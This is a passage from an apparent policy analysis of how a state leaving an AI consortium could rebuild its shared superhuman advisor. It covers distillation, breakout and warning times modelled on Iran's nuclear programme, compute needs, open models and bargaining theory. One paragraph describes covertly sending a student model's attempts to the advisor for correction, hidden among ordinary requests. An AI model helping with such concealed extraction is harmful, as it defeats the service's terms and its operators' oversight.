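*L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]*

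Each *P* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and everything before that token. A token the student gave 99 percent adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one it gave 5 percent adds about 3. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the total loss and moves on to the next answer. Researchers usually train only on solutions that reach a known correct answer, according to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026).

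Saved text records the token the teacher chose but not the ones it nearly chose. Suppose the advisor, naming a wheat disease, gave 60 percent to "rust", 30 percent to "blotch" and 10 percent to "mildew". The archive contains only "rust". If the student could see all three figures, it could train on a different loss at each step:

*L = −Σ q(v) log P(v)*

Here the sum covers every possible next token *v*, and *q(v)* is the teacher's probability for it. The student would then learn that "blotch" was a serious possibility.

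These extra probabilities can carry a surprising amount of information. The term distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the images alone, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student. After they corrected its tendency to choose 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to other digits being 3s.

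A former member would probably not have the model's token probabilities, because officials save the text of its answers. Developers of closed models often withhold the full probabilities. Two models may also divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

Saved answers may contain only the advisor's conclusions or also the reasoning behind them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested both kinds of training text on a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 0.8 percent before training, 3.4 percent after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training on reasoning written by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. On a harder set, it scored 1 percent before training, 11 percent after training on answers alone, and 12 to 16 percent after training on reasoning. The starting scores are so low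 that the model may have failed partly because it set out its answers wrongly, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

The difference was smaller for a student that carries out tasks on websites. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), it completed 41.5 percent of the test tasks after training on the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6 percent after training without it. Cutting off each piece of reasoning after 500 characters gave 31.0 percent, which was worse than removing it, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. An advisor that showed officials a summary of its reasoning would give them something complete, unlike the truncated reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, the student still learned from summaries, though less than from the full reasoning.

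### Fifteen million answers

The earlier example had 200 officials in each state. A larger civil service might have 1,000 officials asking 20 questions a day, 250 days a year. After three years it would have

*1,000 × 20 × 250 × 3 = 15,000,000 answers*

At 1,000 tokens each, that is 15 billion tokens, or roughly 60 gigabytes of plain text, which would fit on a memory stick.

This is a large training set by the standards of published work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with smaller student models trained on R1's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) confirms that the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models used about 800,000 samples. The invented archive has about 19 times as many answers. Those students did better than small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly, without a teacher.

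Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects that the model's comparable training set had 20 billion tokens. The archive would be three-quarters that size.

How much a student model gains from 800,000 examples varies. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, which summarises an article in The Economist, mentions a study published in July in which training on that many examples raised a smaller DeepSeek model's score on a maths test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

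### Why the count misleads

DeepSeek selected its samples to teach reasoning, while officials ask whatever their jobs require. A thousand officials would ask many of the same questions, and most would want short, practical answers. Even if nine in ten of the saved answers taught the student model nothing new, 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number DeepSeek used. Gaps in the archive are a bigger problem than repetition. It could hold 50,000 answers about crops and almost none about designing an experiment, and the former member could no longer ask for more.

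In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says he thinks finding good questions is now often the hardest part of building a training set from a model's answers. A member that expected to leave could have its officials ask the advisor questions chosen for training, though whoever ran the advisor might find this odd.

More data also does little for a weak student. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) trained models to predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to, using scores from five leading models. Tripling the training data raised a simple student's score by only 0.004. Replacing that student with an 8-billion-weight model that read the whole document raised agreement with the teachers from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The task is narrow, but a former member with a huge archive and a poor starting model might see the same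 result.

In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but gained little ability on tasks the answers did not cover. Models trained this way have since done much better on maths and code, partly because they now train on reasoning and start from stronger base models.

A strong teacher can still be too far ahead of its student to teach it well. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many pairs of teachers and students and found no simple rule for which pairs would work. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, often taught a 3-billion-weight student poorly, and for several students the largest teachers worked less well than one with 32 billion weights. The gap between a superhuman advisor and a downloaded model could be wider than any in these tests, although a former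 member could start with a far stronger student than the ones tested.

A former member could also check which of its saved answers the student model is able to use. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes giving a student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest. If the student almost never can, the solution is probably too hard for it for now. The former member could start with the answers its student can finish and return to the others later.

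### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

The lack of reasoning in an archive may be less of a handicap than it seems. In one test for *TraceForge* (2026), researchers gave a student model the same answers from an OpenAI model twice, with different reasoning text attached. The student scored about 59 and 60 percent on two coding tests when the text resembled its own reasoning, but about 4 and 7 percent when the text came from another generator. Scores that low suggest that the second set may have made the student worse rather than merely failing to improve it. Lambert mentions in Interconnects that training on a particular teacher's outputs has unexpectedly made students worse in many cases.

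A former member could use the saved answers for training even if the advisor did not supply the reasoning behind them. A national model could write its own reasoning to reach each answer, and the student could train on that. This should work where the national model is capable of the reasoning required. Where the answer is far beyond its ability, it may write reasoning that sounds plausible but does not lead to the answer.

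*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a public competition in which this limit appeared. The hardest puzzles were cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for digits. A program can solve one by trying many combinations, and anyone can check the result, but student models trained on the solutions did not learn to find new ones. Of 4,355 teams, just over half scored at least 0.85 and only two reached 0.90. The winner reached 0.92 by changing the method. In a separate attempt, leading models failed on several hundred of the hardest puzzles even when given the rule.

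If the joint advisor found its best answers through a long search, a former member would keep those answers but could not search for more. It might have an excellent turbine design and a student model that could explain it well, but be unable to design the next turbine.

### Training with a live teacher

Developers increasingly use a form of distillation that a saved archive cannot support. The student model attempts a problem, and the teacher model then assesses the attempt token by token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V4 model this way. The company first made a specialist model for each field, then had the specialists teach a single student using the student's own attempts.

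The teacher corrects mistakes the student really makes, whereas an archive contains only the teacher's good answers. A student that goes wrong early in a problem may end up somewhere that no saved answer covers. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that one of its students scored 55.0 percent on a maths competition after learning from saved outputs and 74.4 percent with a live teacher. The live teaching used about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.)

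This makes quiet defection more worrying. A member building a rival system at home could send its student model's attempts to the advisor for correction, hidden among ordinary requests to check a document. The service would return only text, not full probabilities, so the teaching would be cruder than DeepSeek's, but it might still help more than several million extra saved answers.

### What developers reported in 2026

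The largest known attempts to copy models from their outputs have been made by companies against other companies, and most of the figures come from the companies that say they were targeted. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic gave much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

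| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

In three years, the civil service in the example would save slightly more exchanges than Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in two weeks. Its answers would also be much shorter. Lambert guessed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns, because the companies were mostly collecting long coding sessions. That would put the total for Moonshot and MiniMax together at 150 to 400 billion tokens.

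Other American organizations have made similar accusations. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

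Part of the dispute is over whether this kind of copying is wrong. Chinese officials told American officials that distillation is a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* notes that American firms often use distillation themselves to make cheap models, and Computer Weekly adds that these firms are accused of training on other people's work without permission. A consortium member's position would differ because it would have obtained its answers lawfully.

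How much the copying helped is harder to settle. Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese companies' progress depended "in significant part" on what they had taken from American models. Anthropic sells the model in question and wants tighter controls on chip exports, so it has reasons to see a large effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the effect. The article that Realtid summarises gives estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones and that the gap could be nearly twice as long without distillation.

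Lambert doubts that the effect is so large or so easy to express in months. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report negligible for a major model, though he accepted that the other two companies had enough exchanges to improve their models. By August, he argued that distillation mattered less than before because companies now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that builders of open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers.

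He is probably right that the answers alone did not produce these models. All five companies in the table had their own experienced researchers and large training operations, so their results show what a capable developer can gain from another company's answers. A former member without such a developer would get less from the same archive.

Anthropic says that in its own research, a student model trained on a leading model's exchanges became better at dangerous biology and hacking even when those exchanges contained little about either. It published no scores for this in the report, so outsiders cannot check it. If this is true, training on good reasoning about farms and hospitals would also make a student model better at weapons research, so restricting a departing member's questions by subject would protect the other members less than it seems to.

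### Which parts of the advisor would come back

Nobody has distilled a teacher that is better than every human expert, so any prediction of the result must extrapolate from weaker teachers. The advisor's manner would be the easiest part to recover. A student model should soon set out problems as the advisor did, ask for the same missing facts and sound as confident. Officials might trust it too much because its answers would look familiar.

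It should also do well on the questions ministries asked most, such as those about routine crop diseases or drafting regulations, because the archive would contain thousands of examples with small variations. Maths and programming look promising too, if the student starts from a strong model and somebody reconstructs the reasoning. Where the advisor found a solution through a long search, the archive would preserve only that solution, not the ability to find others. The student would probably do worst in new situations, where the advisor would have worked out an answer unlike any earlier one and where a government would miss the advisor most.

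The Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and similarly concluded that current distillation methods can preserve selected skills in a smaller system, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

### Could the student overtake its teacher?

Models trained only to imitate a teacher tend to end up below it. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained very small student models to write summaries. One teacher scored 88.6 on a checklist and its student 75.1, while a weaker teacher scored 68.8 and its student 56.9. The weaker teacher's student was hardly better than a model with no distillation.

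Learning from several teacher models helps a little. The 8-billion-weight student in *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* learned from five leading models and matched the best of them, but the researchers could not show that it surpassed that model. A former member could mix the advisor's answers with those of other models, though the other models' answers would add little if the advisor were far ahead.

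ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The paper cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap with Claude but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" it. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

A former member can avoid this trap where a computer can check the work. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning, with no teacher's solutions to copy. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. A former member could use its archive to give a student a good start, then train it further in the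 same way. In maths, programming and perhaps some kinds of engineering simulation, the student could in principle surpass the advisor. This would take a great deal of compute, because the student has to generate its own attempts.

In fields without an automatic check, the member could use its own records as a partial substitute. Suppose the agriculture ministry tried 100 of the advisor's recommendations and 80 worked. If it deleted the 20 failures before training, the student would learn from better advice than the advisor gave on average. The student might then do slightly better than the advisor on similar farms, assuming the 80 had not succeeded by luck.

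No such record exists for many of the questions a government most wants answered. A foreign ministry can follow the advisor's recommendation in a negotiation only once, and it never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Without a way to tell better answers from worse ones, the ministry has no target for further training and should expect its own model to be a weaker copy of the advisor.

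## Breakout time: how fast a former member could rebuild

A former member that wanted more than a weaker copy of the advisor would have to train a comparable system itself. The time this took, its breakout time, would depend mainly on whether it already had enough chips. The other members would also want to know their warning time, which is how much of the breakout time would remain when they discovered the effort. Nuclear negotiators have used both concepts for years, but people still confuse them.

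### The one-year target in the Iran deal

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb. For Iran, analysts generally put that amount at about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the US Secretary of State promised that a deal would extend Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year".

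The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains how the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time. By 2013 Iran had about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Reaching that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in a weapon. The deal limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent and let it enrich with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. With much more enrichment left to do and fewer centrifuges, Iran would have needed about 12 months to break out. By June 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had exceeded its limits, estimates had fallen to between three and six months.

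A country that has the material for a nuclear weapon still needs time to build one. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material but about two years to build a bomb. An AI consortium should likewise count the time until a former member's new system works, not just until the member has the chips.

Iran also kept its experience despite the limits. In 2022 American officials expected a restored deal to give a breakout time of less than 12 months, according to Iran International's *US Officials*. This was probably because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges by then. By the same logic, a former member that handed back its chips would still need less time to break out than a state that had never joined.

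The same article describes breakout as the time the United States needs to detect a bomb programme and respond, which is a different quantity. A 12-month breakout time gives other governments 12 months to respond only if they find out on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that US intelligence expected Iran, if it ever decided to build a bomb, to use secret sites. If inspectors had found such a site ten months into a 12-month effort, governments would have had only two months to act. Limits on equipment lengthen the breakout time, and inspections help governments find out sooner, so they have more of that time to respond.

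### A simple model of the rebuild

Suppose a former member needs *C* months to get enough compute, *S* months to assemble the staff and *D* months to prepare the data. As in the nuclear programmes, these jobs can run side by side, so only the longest counts. It then spends *R* months on training and *E* months on testing. If the others find out after *F* months, its breakout time *T* and their warning time *W* are:

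*T = max(C, S, D) + R + E*

*W = T − F*

The training time depends on the number of chips:

*R = N / (n × s × u)*

Here *N* is the number of operations the training takes, *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the top speed of each chip and *u* is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that.

Nobody knows how much compute training a superhuman advisor would take. Suppose it is 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A million H100s would finish the training in about five months, while 100,000 would need about four years.

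The wait for compute is the easiest part to estimate, because people have timed it. Finke considered two building times for his notice period, four months and 12 months, which refer to very different sites. The four-month figure matches Colossus, a site of about 100,000 chips that xAI fitted into a disused factory in Memphis in 2024. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory*, others had told the company it would take 24 months.

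The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since then, and Epoch AI expected xAI's next site, Colossus 2, to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. A state that copied the four-month build would therefore have about a tenth of the computing capacity of a leading data centre.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a data center to reach a gigawatt from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's plan for Colossus 2, which was due to reach a gigawatt in February 2026. In April it had only about half the computing capacity expected for July, so it seems to be some months behind schedule.

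In the table, the compute waits for the two builders come from that range. The other inputs are invented, and all three cases assume a site of about a million H100 equivalents.

| Months | Already hosts a large data centre | Builds one at the fastest planned pace | Builds one at the slowest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 12 | 43 |
| Staff | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
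| Testing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Breakout time** | **13** | **19** | **50** |
| Others find out after | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **Warning time** | **3** | **16** | **47** |

A former member that already has chips finishes only six months sooner than the faster builder, because it still has to wait for staff. But the other members lose 13 months of warning. If it had quietly recruited its team and prepared its data before leaving, it could finish eight months after it left.

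A state in a hurry could also skip testing. The Arms Control Association points out that a country with one untested bomb would rely on it to work perfectly the first time. A defence ministry using an untested advisor would take a similar risk, though it could keep testing the advisor while other ministries used it.

### What the others could see

The gap in warning time comes from construction. A gigawatt data centre needs enormous cooling equipment, which shows up in satellite images. According to Epoch AI, low-resolution images are available about every three days in clear weather, and sharper ones less regularly. Analysts can estimate a site's future power use from its fans and chillers, although specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half their estimate.

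A researcher with public images can therefore spot a new site within months, and a government with its own satellites could presumably do better. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its database covered only 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

Satellites are much less useful against a former member that already has a data centre. The building looks the same from above whether its chips are running hospital software or training a rival advisor. The remaining members would suspect something from the day the state left, but they might need proof before they could agree on a response, and that proof would have to come from inspectors, informants or spies. This is why the detection time in the table is ten months.

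### Who has enough chips

Very few states could be in the first column without the consortium's help. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. Their chart for October 2025 shows that the other six G7 countries combined had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, fewer than Colossus alone.

That comparison is too harsh, because the database behind the chart covered only about a tenth of the chips that Epoch AI thought companies had received by late 2025. The shares are probably more reliable than the totals. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. For most members of a ten-state consortium, the only large data centre at home would be one the consortium had put there.

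Building a leading cluster would cost a former member more than Abecassis and colleagues estimate in their blueprint. They started with the $3 billion of hardware that xAI bought for its Grok 3 cluster and assumed that the cost of a leading cluster grows 1.9 times a year, which gives $5.7 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's hub puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $30 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that is computing hardware, or around $20 billion, more than three times the blueprint's figure.

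The former member would also need someone to sell it chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the normal wait for a large order at very roughly half a year, assuming a willing seller. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If the remaining members persuaded the suppliers not to sell, the wait for compute could be much longer than 43 months.

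China's experience gives some idea of how many chips a former member could make or smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China also smuggled in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025, according to a median estimate, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Those chips went to many buyers over several years. A smaller state might smuggle 100,000, but a million would be very hard.

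### The advisor at exit and the advisor today

The model so far uses a fixed amount of compute for training an advisor, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. In 2024, Anson Ho and his colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

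Comparisons between individual models suggest much faster gains. Kimi K2.5, an open model, came out in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4, and scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 86 times less compute.

That isn't a rate of progress, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others, and followers can copy methods or learn from a leader's outputs by distillation. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after only three months with about an eighth of the compute, but nobody thinks the whole field improves eightfold in three months. The figure for Grok 4 is also speculative. But a former member would be a follower too, so the faster rates may describe its progress better than Ho's rate does. Gains of 3 and 10 times a year seem reasonable values to try.

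The next table sets the old advisor's training compute at 100. The last column assumes that the consortium's compute grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, about the pace of the largest data centres.

| Years after exit | To match the old advisor, with gains of 3 times a year | To match it, with gains of 10 times a year | Used for the consortium's newest advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
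| 1 | 33 | 10 | 330 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 3,590 |

A former member that has 10 units and never gets more would need about 25 months at the slower rate, or a year at the faster one, to match the advisor it left. Over two years, the consortium's compute would grow from 10 times the former member's to more than 100 times. Better methods don't help the former member close that gap, because the consortium can use them too. They help it match the old advisor only because that advisor doesn't improve.

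The former member could keep pace if its own compute also grew 3.3 times a year. With a tenth of the consortium's compute and gains of 3 times a year, it would stay about one year behind. But more than tripling its compute every year is the kind of expense that led it to join a consortium.

The result could change if the consortium keeps its best methods secret, which would slow the former member unless enough of its returning researchers know them. It could also change if members don't want to pay for ever larger data centres and the consortium's growth stalls. The newest advisor would then improve more slowly, and a persistent former member might catch up.

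A former member with only last year's AI advisor may still be a security threat if that advisor is already better than any human expert at designing weapons. The former member's companies would be at a disadvantage, though, because they would be competing against companies with this year's advisor.

### Waiting before training

A former member with 100,000 chips would need about four years to repeat the advisor's training with the methods of the day it left. It could finish sooner by starting later. If it waits *w* months and the methods improve *g* times a year, it finishes training after

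*w + 48 / g^(w/12)* months

With gains of 3 times a year, a former member's best plan is to wait about 16 months and then train for 11, finishing after 27 months. With gains of 10 times a year, the best plan is to wait about 12 months and train for 5, finishing after 17.

This is awkward for the other members because they would see little during the wait. The former member could recruit staff and prepare data, then build a small site at Colossus speed just before it needed one. At the slower rate of progress, it would start building in month 12 and begin training in month 16. If the others noticed the site three months into construction, and testing took two months after training, they would have 14 months left. Anyone looking only for gigawatt sites might miss it.

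### When anyone can download a good model

A former member might not have to train anything, because it could use an open-weight model. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the analysis found a lag of three months.

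The true gap is probably wider, because developers can tune their models for public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at three months on some abilities in the text of their memo, but at more than six months in a table.

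If the joint advisor were only about as good as the best closed models, a former member could download an equally good model four to eight months after leaving. That is faster than any breakout time in the first table, and the former member would need only enough chips to run the model. Live access would then give members a few months' lead, plus any benefit from using a system they controlled and had tested. The lead might still matter to a defence ministry but would make little difference to an agriculture ministry.

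The idea that a former member could rebuild is less far-fetched than it was in 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

Abecassis and colleagues give several reasons why governments should not rely on open models. One is that some licences restrict use, as Llama's does by prohibiting most military applications. That seems a weak obstacle for a government that already has the weights and has just left a treaty. Their other main reason, which is stronger, is that security agencies will press developers to stop releasing open models once the models become dangerous enough. A system better than every human expert would surely be that dangerous, so the four-month lag may not continue up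 to the joint advisor's level.

Even a weaker open model would give a former member a head start, as Iran's stock of 20 percent enriched uranium did toward weapons-grade material. The former member could skip most of the expensive main training run and spend its compute on the later stages. A ban on new releases would not remove the models people had already downloaded. The consortium would need to revise its estimates of breakout time whenever somebody published a better model, because one release could shorten the time for every member.

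### Which agreements give a first defector the least

An agreement is more tempting to break when the first party to break it would get further ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement that rely on special AI chips. Each chip has an extra processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, that can prove what the chip has been doing or stop it from doing certain things.

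In a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide proof of compliance. A state can stop complying at any time, but the others find out quickly and can respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training above a certain size, and all or most of the members must sign any change to the rules.

Aarne and Petrie model this as a game between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing it is worth 0. There is a probability *p* that the race ends in catastrophe for both, also worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the first to defect wins with probability *q*. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

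*U × (1 − p) × q < 1*

In their main example, *U* is 1.5 and *p* is 10 percent. They chose 10 percent partly because the median researcher in a survey of 2,778 put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. With these values, the agreement holds if *q* is below 74 percent, so a state would need odds of about three to one for defecting to be worthwhile. If *U* is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent.

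They also state that cooperation is stable for any value of *q* if *p* is greater than 1/*U*. This looks like a slip, because their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*, which equals 1/*U* only when *U* is 2. In their main example, the correct threshold is 33 percent rather than 67, so the agreement is more robust than they claim. When *U* is above 2, it is less robust than they claim.

Verification probably gives a first defector a smaller advantage than a ruleset does. If one side starts cheating under verification, the other can use its own unrestricted chips as soon as it finds out, which keeps *q* fairly close to 50 percent. A ruleset slows an open exit because the departing state has to replace its chips. But if a state secretly bypasses the locks, its rivals' chips are still locked when they discover it, and they lose more time unlocking them.

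Aarne and Petrie think a ruleset would be more stable in one case, where a state could do decisive damage within hours of breaking the rules, but they don't find that case plausible at present. They also warn that a verification-based agreement could collapse suddenly, because everyone would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a good deal. There are only two players, with equal prospects, and any detected violation ends the agreement. The model also assumes that losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe. If losing the race were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74 percent limit would fall to 61 percent, so states that found losing tolerable would be more tempted to gamble.

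In a consortium of ten, most members would have almost no chance of winning such a race alone, so the model is most useful for analyzing a member with many chips, such as the United States in Forethought's plan. A defector would lose live access to the joint advisor on leaving, while the others could still use it to speed up their own work. That should lower *q*, unless the defector is the host and keeps the machines. If the consortium had locked its members' chips to enforce a training limit, it would need a quick way to unlock the remaining members' chips.

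## The threat of leaving as bargaining power

A member that could rebuild the advisor might gain from that ability without using it, by threatening to leave unless the others gave it more votes, lower dues or wider access. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such threats in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Managers listen more to people who could leave. But if leaving is very easy, the members who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

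The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas apply this to states in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). For a government, voice means debates, votes and backroom deals, and they find that governments often leave when these fail. A threat to leave makes the other members weigh losing a member against changing the rules. In Forethought's plan, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone, so voting would achieve little for the other members. They might therefore start threatening to leave sooner than they would in a more equal organisation.

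### What a threat is worth

The mathematician John Nash worked out in 1950 how two equally skilled negotiators would divide a gain. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would have if they reached no deal. Let *V* be the value they can create together, *a* the member's outside option and *b* what the others would have without that member. Nash showed that, under a few conditions of fairness and consistency, the member's share *x* is the one that makes (*x − a*)(*V − x − b*) as large as possible. If the two sides can divide the value freely, that gives

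*x = a + (V − a − b)/2*

Each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is the value cooperation adds. In the invented example below, the consortium is worth 100 with the member and 60 without it.

| Situation | Member alone | Others alone | Surplus | Member gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The member has just joined | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| It has saved answers and trained staff | 30 | 60 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
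| It has just joined, and leavers face sanctions | 5 | 60 | 35 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

The member with saved answers and trained staff gets 10 more than it did when it joined, without having to leave, as long as the others believe it could manage alone.

The formula simplifies to *x = (V + a − b)/2*, so for a given *V* only the difference between the two outside options matters. The threat of sanctions therefore helps the others only if the sanctions would hurt the departing member more than them. If sanctions would cut the member's outside option from 10 to 5 but also cut the others' from 60 to 55, the member would still get 25.

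### When an old bargain stops holding

A treaty would probably fix each member's share at the start, while the members' outside options would change every year. Suppose that each year's saved answers add 10 to what a member could do alone, and that a third of the archive's value lapses each year as the advice goes out of date. After *t* years the member's outside option is

*a(t) = 30 × (1 − (2/3)^t)*

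A member's payoff from leaving is 10 after one year, about 21 after three and 26 after five, and it never exceeds 30. A member with a fixed share of 25 would therefore do better by leaving from the fifth year on, even though the members' combined payoff would still be higher if it stayed. The others could keep it by renegotiating its share, which Nash's bargaining rule would by then set at 33.

In this example, the member gains most of its bargaining power in the first few years, but the others could also improve their position in that time. If they trained replacements for the member's engineers and raised the value they could get without the member from 60 to 70, the member's share would fall by 5.

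Timing would matter too. According to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), countries that are losing power are more likely to withdraw because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Rising countries have reason to wait. By analogy, a consortium member would bargain hardest when its archive had nearly stopped gaining value, or just before the others released a much better advisor.

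### What the rule leaves out

Nash's rule assumes that both sides know each other's outside options. But the value of a million saved answers to a former member would be hard to estimate, so a member threatening to leave would have reason to exaggerate it, and the others would have reason to doubt the claim. The two sides could misjudge each other and break up a consortium that both wanted to keep.

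Ken Binmore and other game theorists have also argued that an outside option matters only if a negotiator would use it. A member with a share of 25 and an outside option of 20 would lose by leaving, so on their view the others could ignore its threat. If its outside option rose to 30, the others would have to offer it slightly more than 30, but not 35. This view seems closer to how a consortium would work, because a member would normally keep its live access while it negotiated.

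The rule also applies only to bargaining between two sides. If all ten members were as important as the one in the example, each could claim 25, for a total of 250. Conceding to one member would therefore encourage claims the consortium could not meet.

Finally, the rule leaves out how leaving affects a state's other dealings. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawing from a treaty harms a state's relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade countries that leave international organisations, and that these countries are less likely to win temporary seats on the Security Council. A state that counted only the advice it would lose would therefore overestimate its outside option.

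### North Korea's first notice

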